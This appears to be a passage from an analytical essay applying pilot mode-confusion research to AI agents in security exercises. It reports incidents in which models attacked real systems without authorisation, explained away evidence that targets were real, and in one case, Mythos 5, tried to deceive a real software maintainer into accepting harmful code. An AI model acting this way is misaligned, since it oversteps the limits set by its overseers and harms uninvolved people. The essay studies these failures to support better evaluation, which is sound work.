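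The 5.5% baseline shows that the model rarely drew the conclusion that would have made it stop, even though the company's real name was already in its record. Anthropic found the same problem in the earlier period of testing. Separate instances judged 66% of the evidence to come from the real internet, while the original run labelled 31% that way. When Anthropic replayed this period, the model concluded 75% of the time that it was in a simulation.

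The model's answers fit this pattern. Anthropic asked it 300 times whether it would continue if it knew that its target was real. It said no in 225 answers, but in 210 of those it carried on with the task, usually by arguing that the target was simulated or by narrowing what it planned to do. A rule to stop if the target is real has little effect on an agent that keeps finding reasons to think it isn't.

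The agent also needs a way to stop. When new instructions allowed the research model to end a broken exercise without penalty, it did so every time within four turns of losing its target. The early Opus 4.6 had tried to give up after accidentally making its target unreachable, but the command for ending the exercise didn't work. It tried seven more times during the run. Its first false belief that mattered was about the exit command. In Heymann and Degani's terms, it began in an augmenting state, because it expected a change that the machine could not make.

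### Opus 4.7 was wrong about permission

Opus 4.7 found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. When Anthropic asked whether this was a real operating company, the model said yes 89% of the time. It also said 75% of the time that it was authorised to access the system. It assumed that a system with a matching name that it could reach from the exercise must be in scope.

Anthropic tested the two beliefs separately:

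| Added to the record | Only read pages or data | Changed data, scanned or tried to get past a login | Total acting on the real system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.9% | 20.8% | 69% |
| A record showing that the business was years old | 50% | 16.7% | 67% |
| A banner on the system saying that access was not permitted | 20.8% | 2.1% | 23% |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

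Evidence about permission made a large difference, while more evidence that the company was real made almost none, because the model already believed it was. The banner is a better test of belief than the note, since a model could obey the note's direct prohibition without changing its beliefs.

A researcher who tested only whether the target was real would have concluded that Opus 4.7's beliefs did not affect its actions. An analyst could make the same mistake in a composite model. If the only variable is real or simulated, both the actual and the believed value are "real", and a model checker finds no mismatch. With a second variable for permission, the mismatch appears:

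| Variable | Actual value | Believed value |
|---|---|---|
| Is the target real? | Yes | Yes |
| Is access authorised? | No | Yes |

Even this may overstate how definite the model's belief was. In reruns of key moments, its reasoning questioned ownership or authorisation only 1.5% of the time. When Anthropic asked one further question, about who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that the authorisation did not cover one. The model seems to have acted on an assumption it had never examined.

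### The UK incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in July 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, AI agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 attempts at its security exercises. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the rate for Mythos 5 as nine of 43 runs. In the most serious case, the model tried to deceive the maintainer of a public software project into accepting harmful code, but a person refused it.

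This exercise had internet access by design, unlike those in Anthropic's incidents. AISI said in August that it could not be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real. Willison (2026) quotes the accompanying technical report as calling it "uncertain to what extent the model recognised" that it was acting against real people.

AISI researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) later ran their own version of the test in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. When an agent's earlier record grows too long, a summary replaces it. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to this summary, indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. They then restarted Mythos 5 with simulated tool results, and separately asked it about the maintainer.

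With about four additions, the model began to say more often than not that an attack would cause real harm and was out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs, a result compatible with a true rate as low as 86%. In this experiment, Mythos 5 looks less like the reckless operator than like one whose belief has no effect on its actions. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model continued in 3 of 25 runs, so the instruction changed its behaviour far more than the facts that gave a reason for it.

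This seems to conflict with Anthropic's result, in which a single line ended the original course of action. The position of the text may explain part of the difference, since Anthropic's line was in the latest tool output, while the UK additions were inside a long summary, after which the model could work for up to 50 turns. The measures also differ, because Järviniemi and colleagues counted preparing an attack as continuing it.

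The model had guessed that the maintainer was simulated, and the original summary recorded that guess as fact, using words such as "persona" and "sim" for real people and systems. The researchers replaced these words with neutral wording before their experiments. An analyst who assumes that an agent believes what its record says would need to allow for records that contain the agent's own mistakes.

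The gap between statement and action also depends on what the models are asked. Järviniemi and colleagues found that six of seven models frequently attacked in situations where they said that this would harm a real person. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, only three models (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5) showed a clear gap. The newer Opus 5.5 never continued the attack, but it showed more awareness that it might be in a test, so its restraint may not carry over to ordinary work.

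Anthropic and AISI have both arranged for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate their incidents. Anthropic's agreement covers its four incidents and gives METR access to transcripts and employees for at least eight weeks. AISI is sharing its transcripts. As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published findings on either set.

### Seeing what confirms the assumed mode

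More than twenty years ago, Rachid Hourizi and Peter Johnson raised a similar objection to mode-confusion analysis in their research on pilots. According to Bredereke and Lankenau, they argued that mode error alone does not explain automation surprises. They attributed apparent slips of perception to confirmation bias, in which pilots selectively perceive whatever fits the mode they assume. They also blamed gaps in pilots' knowledge of the task.

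If they are right, showing the mode more clearly may not help, because a pilot who firmly believes the system is in another mode can look at the display without registering what it shows. The composite model assumes that the pilot registers it.

Mythos 5 received every tool output in full but interpreted the evidence with a related bias. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that models made about the maintainer, all in favor of the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. In one, Mythos 5 treated agreement between independent sources about dates as a sign of a good simulation, although such agreement is evidence against a simulation.

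The bias grew as the run went on. Anthropic paused the record at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after committing to its plan, the model acknowledged in nearly nine in ten answers that they might. That share fell to about 15% within 200 actions and was near zero when the model published the software, even though evidence that the systems were real had been accumulating. Anthropic suggests that the initial assumption may have come from the model's training, where many environments really are simulations.

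Defenders of formal analysis reply that a model of the operator can be useful without being accurate. Bredereke and Lankenau argue that a confusion found with an imperfect mental model has some chance of recurring with other people, so designers should look for its cause. They also cite Rushby's argument that most surprises come from poor design. This reasoning supports taking counterexamples seriously, such as the 737's undisplayed altitude, which would mislead even an unbiased pilot. A passing result is harder to defend this way, because an operator may still explain away a clear display.

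An analyst can respond by adding the bias to the model. In place of the read rule, which always corrects the belief, a biased operator would follow these rules:

| What the operator sees | Effect on the belief {simulated} |
|---|---|
| Evidence that fits a simulation | None |
| Evidence of a real system that the operator can explain away | None |
| An explicit statement that the system is real | Becomes {real} |

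A model checker would then find the sequence in which the agent reaches the internet, sees realistic evidence, keeps its belief and acts. The analyst still has to decide which evidence belongs in the second row, and for Mythos 5, only experiments could show that a realistic tool output belonged there and a plain statement in the latest output did not.

### Testing the database agent

The same test would show whether the wipe rule describes a real agent:

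1. Run the agent until it is about to run the reset script, and copy its record.
2. In half the copies, make the latest output show that the setting names dev, and in the other half prod. Keep the wording and position identical.
3. In some copies of each kind, ask which database the script will empty, to check that the change affected the agent's belief.
4. Let the other copies continue, and count how many run the script.

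If the agent runs the script after seeing dev and stops after seeing prod, the rule is a good approximation. The runs in which Opus 5 reread the setting and stopped are consistent with this, but the agent chose to reread, so those may have been its more careful runs. Assigning the readings at random rules out that explanation. A third group of copies could show that the setting has changed without showing the new value. This would distinguish a careful agent, which would reread the setting, from a reckless one, which would run the script.

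A model's belief can also be measured without asking the model. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of four small open models to detect whether each model believed it needed a tool, such as a calculator, to answer reliably. On arithmetic, the models' tool use did not match their need for the tool in 26.5% to 54% of questions. Most of these mismatches arose because the model's action did not follow the signal the classifiers detected, and fewer arose because the signal was wrong. But a classifier can find information inside a model that the model never uses, so this signal may not be a belief in the sense that the composite model requires.

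If the database agent runs the script equally often whichever value it sees, the analyst should delete the condition from the wipe rule so that the agent can wipe in every state. The search then returns a shorter counterexample, in which the agent reads prod and wipes production. The agent's belief is true in this case, so this is not a mode confusion. Announcing every switch would no longer make the design safe, but the indivisible version of the script would still protect production. Similarly, Anthropic believes its own incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended.
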